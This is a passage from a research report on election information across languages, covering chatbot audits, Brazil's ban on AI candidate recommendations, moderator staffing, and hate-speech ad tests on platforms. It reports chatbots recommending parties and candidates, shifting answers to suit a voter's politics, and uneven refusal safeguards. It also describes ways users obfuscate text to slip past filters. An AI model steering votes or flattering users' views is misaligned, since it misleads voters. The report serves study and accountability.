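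The researchers also asked the four chatbots which party a voter worried about workers' rights should choose, and asked the same about a voter worried about the rights of sexual minorities. This gave only eight answers per language, of which seven were neutral in Sinhala, five in Tamil and four in English. Some of the answers graded as biased only left out smaller parties, but others came close to a recommendation. In English, DeepSeek named parties to avoid. Copilot gave the one biased answer in Sinhala, suggesting a particular workers' party in response to the question about workers' rights.

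### Newer chatbots in Spanish and Hindi

The chatbots in these audits date from 2024 and early 2025. Later tests of much better models still found language gaps, even in languages with plenty of text. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models on voting rules in ten US states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 71% of the answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish.

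Each of these percentages is based on 900 answers, so the 16-point gap is far too large to be chance. Every model did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the second most accurate model in English at 84%, lost more than 20 points.

About two-thirds of the decline came from incomplete answers. The models typically gave the main fact correctly but left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of casting a provisional ballot. Outdated and inaccurate answers also rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. When asked simply whether people could vote by mail in their state, the models gave complete answers 42% of the time in Spanish, 35 percentage points less than in English.

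The models cited much the same mix of government and other websites in both languages, so worse sources do not explain the weaker Spanish answers. The Spanish answers were also at least as long. Literal translation caused some of the problems by blurring the difference between terms such as "polling place" and "county election office." Answers without citations, probably produced without a web search, were especially poor, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were complete.

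Spanish is among the languages with the most data for AI, so plentiful text does not guarantee equally good answers. However, these questions were about American rules, which state governments write mainly in English. For a Mexican voter asking about Mexican rules, the official pages would be in Spanish, and the gap might be smaller or even reversed. The ISD researchers also chose states with complicated or recently changed rules, and they tested five of the six models through developer interfaces that may lack the public apps' election safeguards. People using those apps may therefore get better answers, or no answer.

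Suzgun and colleagues found a gap with a different cause when they tested six chatbots on the news. For 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day from each of six BBC news services and put them to the chatbots. Accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi. Without GPT-4o mini, the weakest, the error rate was still about 16% in Hindi, compared with 5% to 8% in the other languages.

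The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English sources. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. One question was about a BBC Hindi article that put Indian sailors' share of the world's merchant seafarers at 7%. A chatbot that searched in English found sources giving 10% to 12% and gave that as its answer, which was a reasonable summary of those sources but not the article's figure.

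Across all six languages, 71.5% of errors came from finding the wrong source or no useful source. Some of the Hindi gap arises because the BBC's Hindi service carries more local, transport and education stories, on which chatbots are less accurate in every language. But Hindi accuracy was also lower when the researchers compared stories on the same topic. In education, for example, the gap was smaller but still present.

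The same problem could affect voters, although none of this was a test of election information. If officials move a polling station in Uttar Pradesh and only a Hindi newspaper reports it, a chatbot relying on English pages may give the old address. The overall scores also overstate the chatbots' accuracy. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

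Rumours are a further difficulty because voters may repeat them in their questions. Someone who has read the false notice about Ghana's election might ask why the vote has moved to 9 December, rather than when it is. In the news test, chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on normal questions scored 19% to 70% when a question contained a subtle false detail. The worst of them accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

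The ISD results look much more reassuring. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models rejected false or misleading election claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Most of these claims concerned well-known American controversies that journalists had already checked, such as voting by noncitizens. A new rumour in Twi is more like the altered news stories, since there may be no fact-check for the chatbot to find.

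The two 2026 tests show that newer models can still have large gaps between languages. Neither test included a low-resource language, so we can't infer from them whether chatbots can now answer a Ghanaian voter in Ga.

### When declining is better than answering

Democracy Reporting International and AfricTivistes both recommend that chatbots decline election questions until they can answer them reliably. The case for this is strongest where a chatbot is nearly always wrong. In Ghana, Gemini declined 40 of 55 questions, and every answer it gave was wrong or only partly right. If it had declined the remaining questions too, voters would not have lost any fully correct answers.

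In Sri Lanka, Gemini answered every question and was the most accurate of the four chatbots. Blocking all its answers would have kept 5 false or misleading answers and 6 partly correct ones from voters, but also 37 correct ones.

Whether a chatbot should answer or decline depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If declining does neither good nor harm, answering is better when the correct answers do more good in total than the wrong ones do harm. Counting partly correct answers as wrong, Gemini's ratio of correct to wrong answers in Sri Lanka was 37 to 11, or about 3.4. It should therefore have answered unless a wrong answer did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a correct one did good.

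In Ghana, the best policy would have differed between languages even for the same chatbot. ChatGPT's ratio was 8 to 3 in English, or about 2.7, but at best 2 to 9 in Akan, or about 0.2. It could reasonably have answered in English and declined in Akan. Claude's ratio in Akan was at least 4.5, so a blanket block on that language would have removed one of the few useful sources in the audit. In Ga, no chatbot gave useful answers.

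The right ratio also depends on the question. Most voters can learn the election date from the radio or a neighbour, so a correct answer adds little, while a wrong date could make someone miss the vote. A voter who can't reach the polling station has fewer people to ask about proxy voting, so a correct answer helps more. Claude sometimes answered questions about proxy voting well in Akan and Dagbani.

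Declining to answer also does more harm if the voter has nowhere else to look. An English speaker can read the Electoral Commission's website, but the Ghana audit did not check whether equivalent information was available in Dagbani or Ga. For someone who asked in Ga because they don't read English, the phone number of an official who speaks Ga would be more useful than a link to an English web page.

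Chatbots also decline election questions at different rates in different languages. In 2024, Stanusch and colleagues tested Copilot with 50 questions about the European Parliament election and 50 about the US presidential election. They asked each question twice in each of ten European languages, using translations checked by native speakers. Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election when they were asked in English but only 23% when they were asked in Greek. For the US election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German.

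The number of speakers doesn't explain these differences, since Copilot blocked fewer questions in German than in Polish, which has fewer speakers. Wording also mattered. In a smaller test with prompts that differed only in a few key terms, Copilot blocked 74% of the Dutch prompts with US election terms, but only 39% of those with European election terms. This suggests that the blocking layer relied partly on recognising particular words and recognised them less reliably outside English.

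Copilot's safeguards were strongest in English, the language in which Democracy Reporting International later found its answers in Ghana to be most accurate. A sensible policy would have made them strongest in the languages where its answers were least accurate. Gemini was much more consistent. In a smaller test in five languages, it declined 98% of the election questions, while ChatGPT declined very few.

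When the researchers repeated part of the Copilot test three months later, the language gap had almost disappeared. Copilot now blocked about 30% of questions in all four languages they tried. The gap had closed mainly because the safeguard had become much weaker in English, where the rate fell from 90% to 30%, and in Polish, where it fell from 80% to 28%.

Gemini's refusal rate also varied between elections. It declined 73% of questions in Ghana, 93% in Senegal and none in Sri Lanka. Democracy Reporting International suggests that Google may have changed its policy or may apply it differently in different countries. The date of the Senegal test is uncertain. If it took place in April 2025, the same month Gemini answered every question about Sri Lanka, a difference between countries would be the more likely explanation. If it took place before the 2024 vote, a change of policy would explain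 the results equally well.

### Brazil's ban on recommending candidates

Brazil legally requires chatbots to decline some election requests. In March 2026, its Superior Electoral Court (TSE) banned them from ranking or recommending candidates, giving opinions, or favouring a candidate directly or indirectly. They may still explain how to register or where to vote. Because plenty of text exists in Portuguese, Brazil shows how well such a rule works when language is not much of an obstacle.

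The institute ITS Rio put a nearly identical set of questions to seven chatbots in March 2026, before the rule was published, and again in May. They included "Who should I vote for?" and questions about the best candidate for president, for governor in five states, and for dealing with crime, health or the economy. The average share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates rose from 66% to 78%:

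| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

The rise is due entirely to Meta AI. Without it, the average falls from 77% to 74%. In March, Meta AI systematically blocked questions about the election. In early April, Meta replaced its Llama model with Muse Spark, and by May the chatbot was ranking candidates in every answer, sometimes with a section on social media opinion. ITS Rio thinks the new model may have caused the change. If so, a routine update removed a safeguard just as the law began to require it.

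ITS Rio counts any ordering of candidates as a ranking, including by their position in opinion polls, because no court had yet settled what the rule's terms meant. In one answer, Claude said it would be wrong to name a best candidate and then summarised recent polls. That is very different from Grok's advice to regard one candidate as having the best record on reducing violence. The figures therefore show how often chatbots may have broken a strict reading of the rule, but they probably overstate how often chatbots told people how to vote.

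When a user asked who was the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity called one candidate the strongest name and cited an 82.5% chance of victory from Polymarket, a foreign betting site, though the user had not asked who was likely to win. DeepSeek often declined to recommend anyone and sent users to the electoral court's website instead.

ITS Rio found factual errors in only 4% of answers in each round. It reports one serious error in March, a Perplexity answer denying that Brazil would hold a presidential election in 2026. In May, the errors were mostly outdated details, such as a candidate's former party.

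Between 24 June and 1 July, the campaign group Ekō asked four chatbots 25 questions about candidates, voting rules and conspiracy theories, using fictional voters with right-wing, progressive and neutral profiles. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that 24% of Meta AI's answers were partly or completely wrong, compared with 12% for ChatGPT and Grok and 8% for Gemini. Some chatbots also changed their answers to suit the voter's politics.

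ChatGPT and Gemini had higher error rates in Sri Lanka, at 27% and 23%, than in Brazil. The Brazilian test came more than a year later and used different questions, so improvements in the models may explain the difference just as well as the language does. Even in Portuguese, a well-resourced language, about one in four Meta AI answers contained a mistake.

Those users may include many people with limited internet access. Cetic.br's *Painel TIC* survey of Brazilian internet users found that ChatGPT was the most mentioned AI tool, at 47%. Among those who went online only by phone, 38% reported using Meta's AI in WhatsApp. Voters with the fewest ways to check an answer may therefore be relying on the chatbot that made the most mistakes in Ekō's test.

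The research centre InternetLab examined how AI tools responded to requests about the 2026 election and found that they had reinforced distrust in the electoral system, according to *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* (Mori, 2026). In the ISD test, by contrast, models rejected false claims about American elections at a high rate.

On 28 July, the court's president then ordered platforms to describe how they moderate election content, but let them keep some data about AI confidential, as Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda big techs explicarem moderação de conteúdo eleitoral* (2026) reports. Eleven platforms filed documents. Mendes (2026), in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA*, notes that the documents mention labels for AI content and ways to avoid recommending a vote.

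OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), filed on 16 August, has a public part and a part that only authorised readers can see. Confidentiality may make a safeguard harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the safeguard works. Two days later, a coalition of 66 organisations published a review of platforms' policies, including those for AI tools. The review found significant gaps in how they protected the election, according to Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says* (2026).

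ITS Rio and Ekō ran their tests before the companies filed these plans, so the tests can't show whether the plans changed the chatbots' behaviour. By early September, prosecutors were investigating the technology companies and had asked the court for information about its meetings with AI platforms, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026).

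## Who moderates which languages on social platforms

Human moderators may have to judge posts that users report or that automated filters can't classify. Platforms publish the number of moderators per language mainly for the official languages of the European Union. These figures show that X, formerly Twitter, had far fewer moderators per post in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic than in English. Most platforms give no figures for languages such as Hausa or Amharic, so the best evidence on moderation in less-resourced languages comes from interviews with moderators and users.

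### From a report to an appeal

The most detailed interviews are in *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group. It examines Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua (a group of Indigenous languages in South America). It draws on a survey of 562 frequent social media users and interviews with 69 people, including moderators, company staff and digital rights experts.

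Suppose a user in Tanzania reports a post, mostly in Kiswahili with some English, that threatens opposition supporters if they turn up to vote. The platform first has to send the report to someone who can read the post. If its software classifies the post as English, the report may go to a moderator who knows nothing about Tanzania, because some vendors give moderators English posts from around the world.

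If no reviewer reads the language of a post, the platform may use machine translation. One company representative told Elswah and colleagues that their company sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Some moderators in the Tamil study received posts already translated into English, with no indication of the original language. A reviewer who saw only a literal translation of the Kenyan threat about "removing the spots" would probably have let it through.

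Translation can change a reviewer's judgment even in a language with plenty of data. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes an experiment in which people read posts either in Mandarin or in English translation and judged whether the posts broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers judged the harm in the translated posts differently from native speakers who read the originals.

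The report then goes into a queue. Moderators said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day or lose income. In an eight-hour shift with a one-hour break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds per item. This may be enough time to recognize an obvious scam, but not to check whether an unfamiliar nickname refers to a local candidate.

Even a moderator who understands a post needs a rule that covers it to act on it. Tamil users said platforms left caste-based harassment online because rules written in the United States did not list caste as a protected characteristic. Former Quechua moderators worked with rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some harmful Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent, so the moderators could not cite a rule against posts that used them.

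If the moderator leaves the threat online, the user can try to appeal, but may not find the relevant rules in Kiswahili. Some users ask a civil society group with contacts at the company to take up the case. Digital rights advocates told the researchers that companies responded slowly and sometimes not at all.

Meta's Oversight Board is the highest level of appeal for Facebook and Instagram. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, analysed 147 of its decisions from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 80 concerned the Global South, 45 the Global North and 22 both, even though most appeals come from the Global North. The Board's rulings did not differ significantly by language, but this comparison covered only 72 full reviews, too few to detect a modest difference.

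In English cases, Meta more often reversed its own decision once the Board became involved, while cases in other languages more often went to a full panel. This may be because Meta recognises its mistakes more easily in English. The language of 75 cases was missing from the Board's records, and Chala counted these as English, which probably makes the difference look smaller than it is.

The Oversight Board can get a bad rule changed, as it did with the Kikuyu word *tugeges*, but Meta took about five months to restore the comment it had removed in that case. An appeal that takes this long would not help a voter who reported a threat the week before an election.

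### Outsourcing and dialects

Platforms hire many of their moderators through outsourcing companies. Elswah and colleagues identified four that handled the languages in their study: Teleperformance, Majorel (which Teleperformance later bought), Sama and Concentrix. The companies had offices in Kenya, Morocco, Tunisia and Peru. The researchers could not identify any vendors for Tamil.

These vendors often advertised the job as "customer service" or "data annotation". Applicants for Kiswahili work had to pass an English test, but interviewers asked moderators little or nothing about the region they would cover. Training usually lasted two weeks and included examples from the pages of American celebrities. It ended with a dialect test and a test on the platform's rules, and moderators described both as easy.

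Vendors in East Africa mostly hired people from the country where they had an office, to avoid arranging visas. As a result, Kenyans did most of the Kiswahili moderation, although Tanzania has more Kiswahili speakers. A Tunisian moderator might have to judge posts in Gulf Arabic. Companies expected a few Quechua speakers to cover varieties that differ widely and have no fixed spelling, and to review Spanish posts from across South America. So even if a platform truthfully reports that it has Arabic or Quechua moderators, they may not understand a particular post.

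Sending posts to moderators by country as well as language could help, but it creates other problems. Meta, X and YouTube apply largely the same rules everywhere, with some temporary changes for elections and crises. TikTok adapts some of its rules to regions or countries. For example, it allowed Kenyan users to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed similar videos from Tanzania. Moderators said they often forgot which version applied where. Local rules can also restrict people who challenge local norms. For example, TikTok allowed women in Tunisia to wear clothing in videos that it did not allow in the Gulf.

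JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content in their own language and adapts its rules to each country. It relies mainly on people rather than automated systems. Elswah and colleagues describe its users as largely satisfied, but it has only about three million of them. A platform that follows each country's laws may also have to enforce laws against political speech.

### What users experience and how they adapt

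The survey found large differences in how often people had lost posts or had them restricted:

| Language | Had content removed or restricted | Feared that platforms would silence them |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 57.8% | 76% |
| Quechua | 42.2% | 66% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41.4% | 61% |
| Kiswahili | 22.4% | 65% |

Each language had between about 110 and 160 respondents, so the gap between Tamil and Kiswahili is far too large to be due to chance. But the respondents were frequent users, and regional partners, including digital rights groups, helped recruit them. They may have been more likely than other users to post about politics and lose content as a result.

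The survey also doesn't measure how many removals were mistakes. Kiswahili speakers may have lost fewer posts because moderators made fewer errors, or because platforms checked less of what they wrote. Kiswahili respondents reported better results when they flagged other people's posts, which is some evidence against the second explanation. The survey had no English-speaking comparison group, so it doesn't measure a gap with English.

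Many users had found ways around moderation. Maghrebi Arabic speakers left the dots off Arabic letters, replaced letters with numbers and used a watermelon emoji to refer to Palestine. Tamil speakers put spaces or asterisks inside words and cropped or blurred political symbols. Some Quechua speakers avoided moderation by writing in Quechua instead of Spanish, because they had noticed that platforms often left Quechua posts alone. Someone spreading a false polling date could exploit the same weakness.

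In North and East Africa, when ordinary reports failed to get harmful posts removed, groups of users reported the same page at the same time. This tactic can also silence a journalist or an opponent, particularly if the moderators can't read the posts well.

### Moderators per post in EU disclosures

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish information about their moderators' languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) compared six companies using reports from summer 2023 to autumn 2024. Because a language with more posts needs more moderators, the paper also estimated how much content each language had on X and YouTube.

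For X, they used 375 million tweets from a single day, and for YouTube a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Software identified the language of each item, and the researchers corrected its estimates using labels from native speakers, as a summary of the study explains. They then compared each language with English:

relative staffing = (moderators in the language ÷ content in the language) ÷ (English moderators ÷ English content)

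Published data for X allow a rough version of this calculation. Zhong, in *Report shows that Twitter only has a handful of moderators*, gives the counts that X reported in October 2023. More than 90% of its 2,294 moderators for the EU, about 2,100 people, worked mainly in English. The shares of tweets below come from one day in September 2022.

| Language | Moderators | Share of tweets | Moderators per 1% of tweets | Compared with English |
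|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 2,100 | 27.6% | 76 | 100% |
| German | 81 | 0.7% | 116 | 152% |
| French | 52 | 1.6% | 33 | 43% |
| Spanish | 20 | 6.7% | 3 | 4% |

The researchers' own figures, which average several reports and use corrected language estimates, put Spanish and Arabic at 7% of English's moderator allocation on X and Portuguese at 9%, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. X had 27 moderators for every million English posts a day, so 7% is about two for every million in Spanish. On YouTube, the languages the study classifies as Global South averaged 55% of English's allocation.

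English is only a benchmark, and its 27 moderators per million posts may be too few. X also had just one moderator for Bulgarian and about as many for Italian, although Italian had 78 times as many posts. About 16 million people in the EU used X without any moderator for their national language. Many of them would still have had moderators for some of their posts, because the languages without moderators averaged only 31% of tweets in the countries where they were official.

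EU disclosures contain little information about moderation in Hausa or Amharic because most platforms give figures only for EU languages. A platform that gives no figure for a language could have no moderators for it, or could have a team in Nairobi that it did not have to report. Even the figures for Spanish and Portuguese may be incomplete if companies leave out separate teams for Latin America. The counts also don't show which dialects the moderators speak, how many reports they handle or how accurate their decisions are.

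Platforms also have to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X had done so. YouTube gave overall figures, which showed that its systems caught almost none of the violations in users' posts but nearly all of those in advertisements. Such a large gap within one company suggests the two figures may not measure the same thing.

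### What more moderators could achieve

A later study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much hate speech X's moderators could stop in each language. It used the labelled *HateDay* tweets from September 2022 and the moderator counts from October 2023. In the simulation, a filter ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they were getting, and moderators worked down the list.

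The researchers assumed that hate speech took up 31% of moderators' work, that each moderator reviewed 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and that three people checked every tweet. On those assumptions, the 20 Spanish-language moderators would be equivalent to about six people working full-time on hate speech, who could review around 1,650 of the roughly 12 million new Spanish tweets each day.

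In a simulation with these staffing levels, moderation prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. The reduction was substantial in English, French and German, but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The simulation assumes more careful checking than platforms probably do, so real moderators could review more tweets, but they would have to work far faster to make up for their small numbers.

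Twitter had far more moderators for some languages than for others, but the share of hateful tweets that disappeared did not differ detectably by language. Five months after users posted the tweets, only 20.4% were gone, including any they had deleted themselves. The share was no higher in German, despite the many German moderators in the later count. Tweets calling for violence were also no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets. Hateful tweets are rare, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference between languages. Still, the results suggest that adding moderators does little if the platform doesn't direct them to the worst posts.

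Tonneau and colleagues also calculated that the moderation needed to prevent 80% of engagement with hate in eight languages would cost about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. English would account for about $66 million, German for $21 million, and Arabic, French, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish together for more than $310 million.

That share is high despite lower wages. The researchers assumed hourly pay of $4.53 for Arabic and $10.94 for Spanish, compared with $15.15 for German and $20 for English. But some of these languages have many more tweets than German, and filters are often worse at ranking them, so moderators have to read more harmless tweets to find the hateful ones, which raises the cost. With one reviewer per tweet, moderating all eight languages would cost much less, at 2.6% of revenue.

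### Does spending follow revenue and regulation?

The usual explanation for these gaps is that companies spend most where they earn most or where governments can punish them. *Inequalities and Content Moderation* (De Gregorio and Stremlau, 2023) makes this argument about Africa, linking the shortage of both moderators and AI systems to companies' view that African markets matter little to their profits.

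*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who worked on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic, Quechua and related problems. One former Meta employee said the company's trust and safety team had put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets, and that Europe also mattered because of its revenue and regulations. This is one person's account, and only four of the 22 had worked in trust and safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok.

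The best-known figure comes from an internal Facebook document, made public in 2021, which showed that 87% of the company's global misinformation budget went to the United States, home to about 10% of its users. Taken at face value, this means Facebook spent about 60 times as much per user in the United States as elsewhere. Facebook objected that the figure was incomplete because it left out the company's outside fact-checking partners, most of whom worked in other countries. The figure is evidence of Facebook's priorities at that time, but it is too old to describe Meta's current spending.

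X's moderator counts fit the economic explanation only in part. Spanish had almost ten times as much content as German but a quarter as many moderators. Germany is a wealthy advertising market, and its law on illegal online content allowed fines of up to €50 million. Italy is also wealthy and subject to the same EU rules as Germany, yet X reported only two moderators for Italian. Bulgarian had a high ratio of moderators to content because even one moderator is a lot for a language with 92,000 tweets a day.

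Companies also treated the same languages very differently. YouTube gave most EU languages proportionally more moderators than English, while X gave most of them far fewer. Advertising in Spanish or Arabic is unlikely to be so much more valuable to YouTube that it explains the difference between 55% and 7.5%. Management decisions probably also matter, and the amount of harmful content on each platform may too.

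Tamil has more than 80 million speakers, but a large number of speakers was evidently not enough for one US-based social media company to consider adapting its enforcement to a language. A policy lead there told Elswah and colleagues that staff considered it only in a crisis or under government pressure. TikTok adapted its rules for North and East Africa while trying to attract users there, so the prospect of growth may also persuade a company to invest.

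Regulation can increase staffing without improving enforcement. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that German removal rates were no higher because regulators fined companies for reporting and procedural failures rather than for leaving illegal posts online. They did not test this explanation, but it is a plausible reason a company might hire German moderators and still leave most hate speech up.

The economic explanation therefore fits the broad pattern better than it fits individual languages. Testing it directly would require revenue figures by language, which none of these studies had.

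### Data that local researchers cannot get

Outside researchers could help companies moderate languages that the companies have invested little in, but many of the experts Shahid and colleagues interviewed could not get the data they needed. Meta, X and Reddit had restricted access to users' posts, and TikTok gave research access only to people in the United States and Europe. A researcher in Nairobi might therefore be unable to study TikTok videos about a Kenyan election.

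A Swahili researcher said that by Kenya's 2022 election, people spreading hatred had begun to use phrases from a popular song as well as *madoadoa*. The researcher could not get older or recent posts to trace how the language had changed.

Some experts had built datasets and tools that platforms could use. Small companies said large ones were often interested, but only if the work was free. A Quechua linguist who offered to help Google build a better collection of texts said Google had suggested volunteering. The linguist also said translation software based on grammatical rules worked better for Quechua than systems that needed large amounts of text.

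These interviews support much of what the moderators and users said, but they aren't fully independent evidence. The two studies covered the same four languages, and Elswah worked on both. The experts also stood to gain from better access and paid work, although the restrictions they described apply whatever their motives.

### Coverage and cuts since 2024

In their EU reports up to autumn 2024, Meta, TikTok and YouTube listed moderators for nearly all of the EU's official languages, while X, LinkedIn and Snapchat listed them for fewer. These reports don't include comparable information on African or Asian languages, and they predate several cuts.

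TikTok cut hundreds of jobs in October 2024 as it moved towards AI moderation. The Media Leader reported that TikTok put hundreds of UK moderation jobs at risk in 2025 for the same reason. Meta also scaled back its moderation in 2025 and adopted an approach closer to X's. None of these announcements shows how many moderators each language lost.

Replacing moderators with AI is riskier in languages where filters perform badly. Newer models still have this problem. When Tonneau and colleagues tried GPT-5.1 on the *HateDay* tweets, it caught most hate speech only by also flagging many harmless tweets. A platform that removes human review in one of these languages must either leave more hate online or delete more legitimate posts.

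## Tests of platforms' election rules: advertisements, crowd notes and removals

Moderator counts show how much effort a platform puts into a language, but not whether it enforces its rules in that language. Campaign groups have tested enforcement by trying to buy advertisements that break the rules. In Africa, Asia and Latin America, platforms approved most of these advertisements. When the groups also submitted English versions, platforms usually approved those too, so the tests are better evidence of weak enforcement in particular countries than of a gap between languages.

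### How the advertising test works

Researchers write short advertisements that plainly break a platform's published rules, often by copying hate speech or false claims already in circulation. They schedule the advertisements for a future date, record whether the platform approves or rejects each one, and delete them before they run. They use advertisements rather than ordinary posts because a post would go live at once and spread the material.

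Global Witness has run most of these tests, usually with partners. Its *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023) explains that the test advertisements avoid coded expressions such as the Kenyan *madoadoa*. Several said outright that people of a certain ethnicity should be killed. Meta says it holds advertisements to a stricter standard than posts, so Global Witness infers that the same text would be even more likely to be allowed as a post. That may be true of the automated review, but users can report posts, whereas they never see the test advertisements.

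The table below gives the main results from the Global South. The Brazilian figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Global Witness and NetLab's *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on repeated failures by Meta* (2023), and the South African figures come from Global Witness' *We need to kill them* (2023). Global Witness' *YouTube approves disinformation ads in India ahead of general election* describes the YouTube test, which the digital rights group Access Now helped run. Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024) covers Facebook in the same election. The most recent test is by Amnesty International (2026).

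| Test | Platform | Submitted | Approved | English versions approved | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2022 | Facebook | 10 Swahili, 10 English | 20 | 10 of 10 | It has Swahili-speaking teams, but people and machines make mistakes |
| Brazil, August 2022 | Facebook | 10 Portuguese | 10 | None submitted | It had prepared extensively for the election |
| Brazil, September and October 2022 | Facebook | 30 Portuguese, in three batches | 14 | None submitted | The sample was very small |
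| Brazil, January 2023 | Facebook | 16 Portuguese | 14 | None submitted | The sample was not representative |
| South Africa, June 2023 | Facebook | 10 English, 10 Afrikaans, 9 Xhosa, 9 Zulu | 36 | 9 of 10 | Reviewers can check advertisements again after they go live |
| South Africa, June 2023 | TikTok and YouTube | The same 38 on each | 38 on each | 10 of 10 on each | TikTok has moderators who speak Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu; Google did not reply |
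| India, 2024 | YouTube | 16 each in English, Hindi and Telugu | 48 | 16 of 16 | The testers deleted the advertisements before the remaining reviews |
| India, May 2024 | Facebook | 22 in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada | 14 | No breakdown by language | Political advertisers need authorisation and must obey the law |
| Brazil, 2026 | Facebook | 14 false and 1 neutral, all Portuguese | 8 of the false ones | None submitted | No reply by publication |

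### What happened to the English versions

In Kenya, Facebook approved 17 of the 20 advertisements straight away, according to Nation's *Facebook operations risk being suspended over hate speech*. Facebook stopped the other three, which were in English, for bad grammar and swearing, but approved them after the researchers corrected the grammar and removed the swear words, leaving the hate speech in. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the researchers as writing that this was the first of their tests to raise serious questions about Facebook's moderation in English.

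YouTube's results in India are even harder to explain by language. The testers made a video of each of 16 false texts in each of the three languages, and YouTube approved them all. The News Minute's *YouTube cleared ads threatening election integrity in India, says report* quotes one text that told voters they would all automatically receive a postal ballot because of infectious diseases. A reviewer has to know how Indians vote to reject that claim, whatever language the video is in.

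YouTube had done much better in the United States. Before the 2022 midterm elections, it rejected all ten English and all ten Spanish advertisements and banned the testers' channel, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S.* It also stopped all four English advertisements in a British test in 2024. YouTube therefore blocked false election claims in English in two rich countries but approved them in India. The American test came before the Indian one, so gradual improvement can't explain the difference. However, the claims were not the same, and Google's systems may have handled more false claims about American voting.

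Facebook's American results are a warning against reading much into one round. Global Witness and its partner at New York University submitted ten English and ten Spanish advertisements three times around the 2022 midterms:

| Round | English approved | Spanish approved |
|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation, sent from the United Kingdom | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The same advertisements two days later, sent from the United States | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
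| Death threats against election workers | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All three | 14 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

Taken alone, the second round would suggest that Facebook neglects Spanish, while the third would suggest the opposite. In both disinformation rounds, advertisements with a changed election date, the same trick as the false polling notice in Twi, were approved in English and rejected in Spanish.

Global Witness concludes that Meta puts more effort into moderation in the United States than elsewhere, regardless of language. The evidence fits this conclusion fairly well. It fits a simple division between rich and poor countries less well, because Facebook approved all 12 extreme advertisements in a test in Norway, three of them in English. Global Witness's account of its British results also notes that in a 2024 test in Ireland, TikTok missed every false advertisement while YouTube caught 14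 of 16.

The African tests still show a faint sign of a language gap. In a second South African test, Global Witness and the Legal Resources Centre submitted ten hateful advertisements about women journalists, each in English, Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu, to four platforms. RTÉ reports that Facebook and TikTok approved all 40, while YouTube approved all 40 but flagged 21. X halted two, both in English. In the first South African test, Facebook rejected only one text, in its English and Afrikaans versions, and approved the Xhosa and Zulu versions.

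In the Kenyan and South African tests combined, platforms stopped seven of the 150 submissions in English or Afrikaans, at least at first, and none of the 144 in Swahili, Xhosa or Zulu. This is weak evidence of a gap between languages, since three of the seven were rejected over grammar and swearing, and two were the same text in two languages. But the tests had little chance of revealing a gap, because platforms approved nearly everything in every language.

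### Brazil from 2022 to 2026

Facebook improved quickly after Global Witness's first test in Brazil, then seems to have stopped improving. In August 2022, it approved all ten false advertisements that Global Witness submitted. When Global Witness submitted the same ten from a new account in September, Facebook approved four.

Facebook also approved only five of ten new Brazilian advertisements in September, so Meta's systems had probably learned something more general than how to recognise those ten texts. Foxglove's *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022) leaves the narrower explanation possible. It reports that the Meta executive Nick Clegg wrote after the Kenyan test that the pressure had helped the company's AI systems find "the same or similar content".

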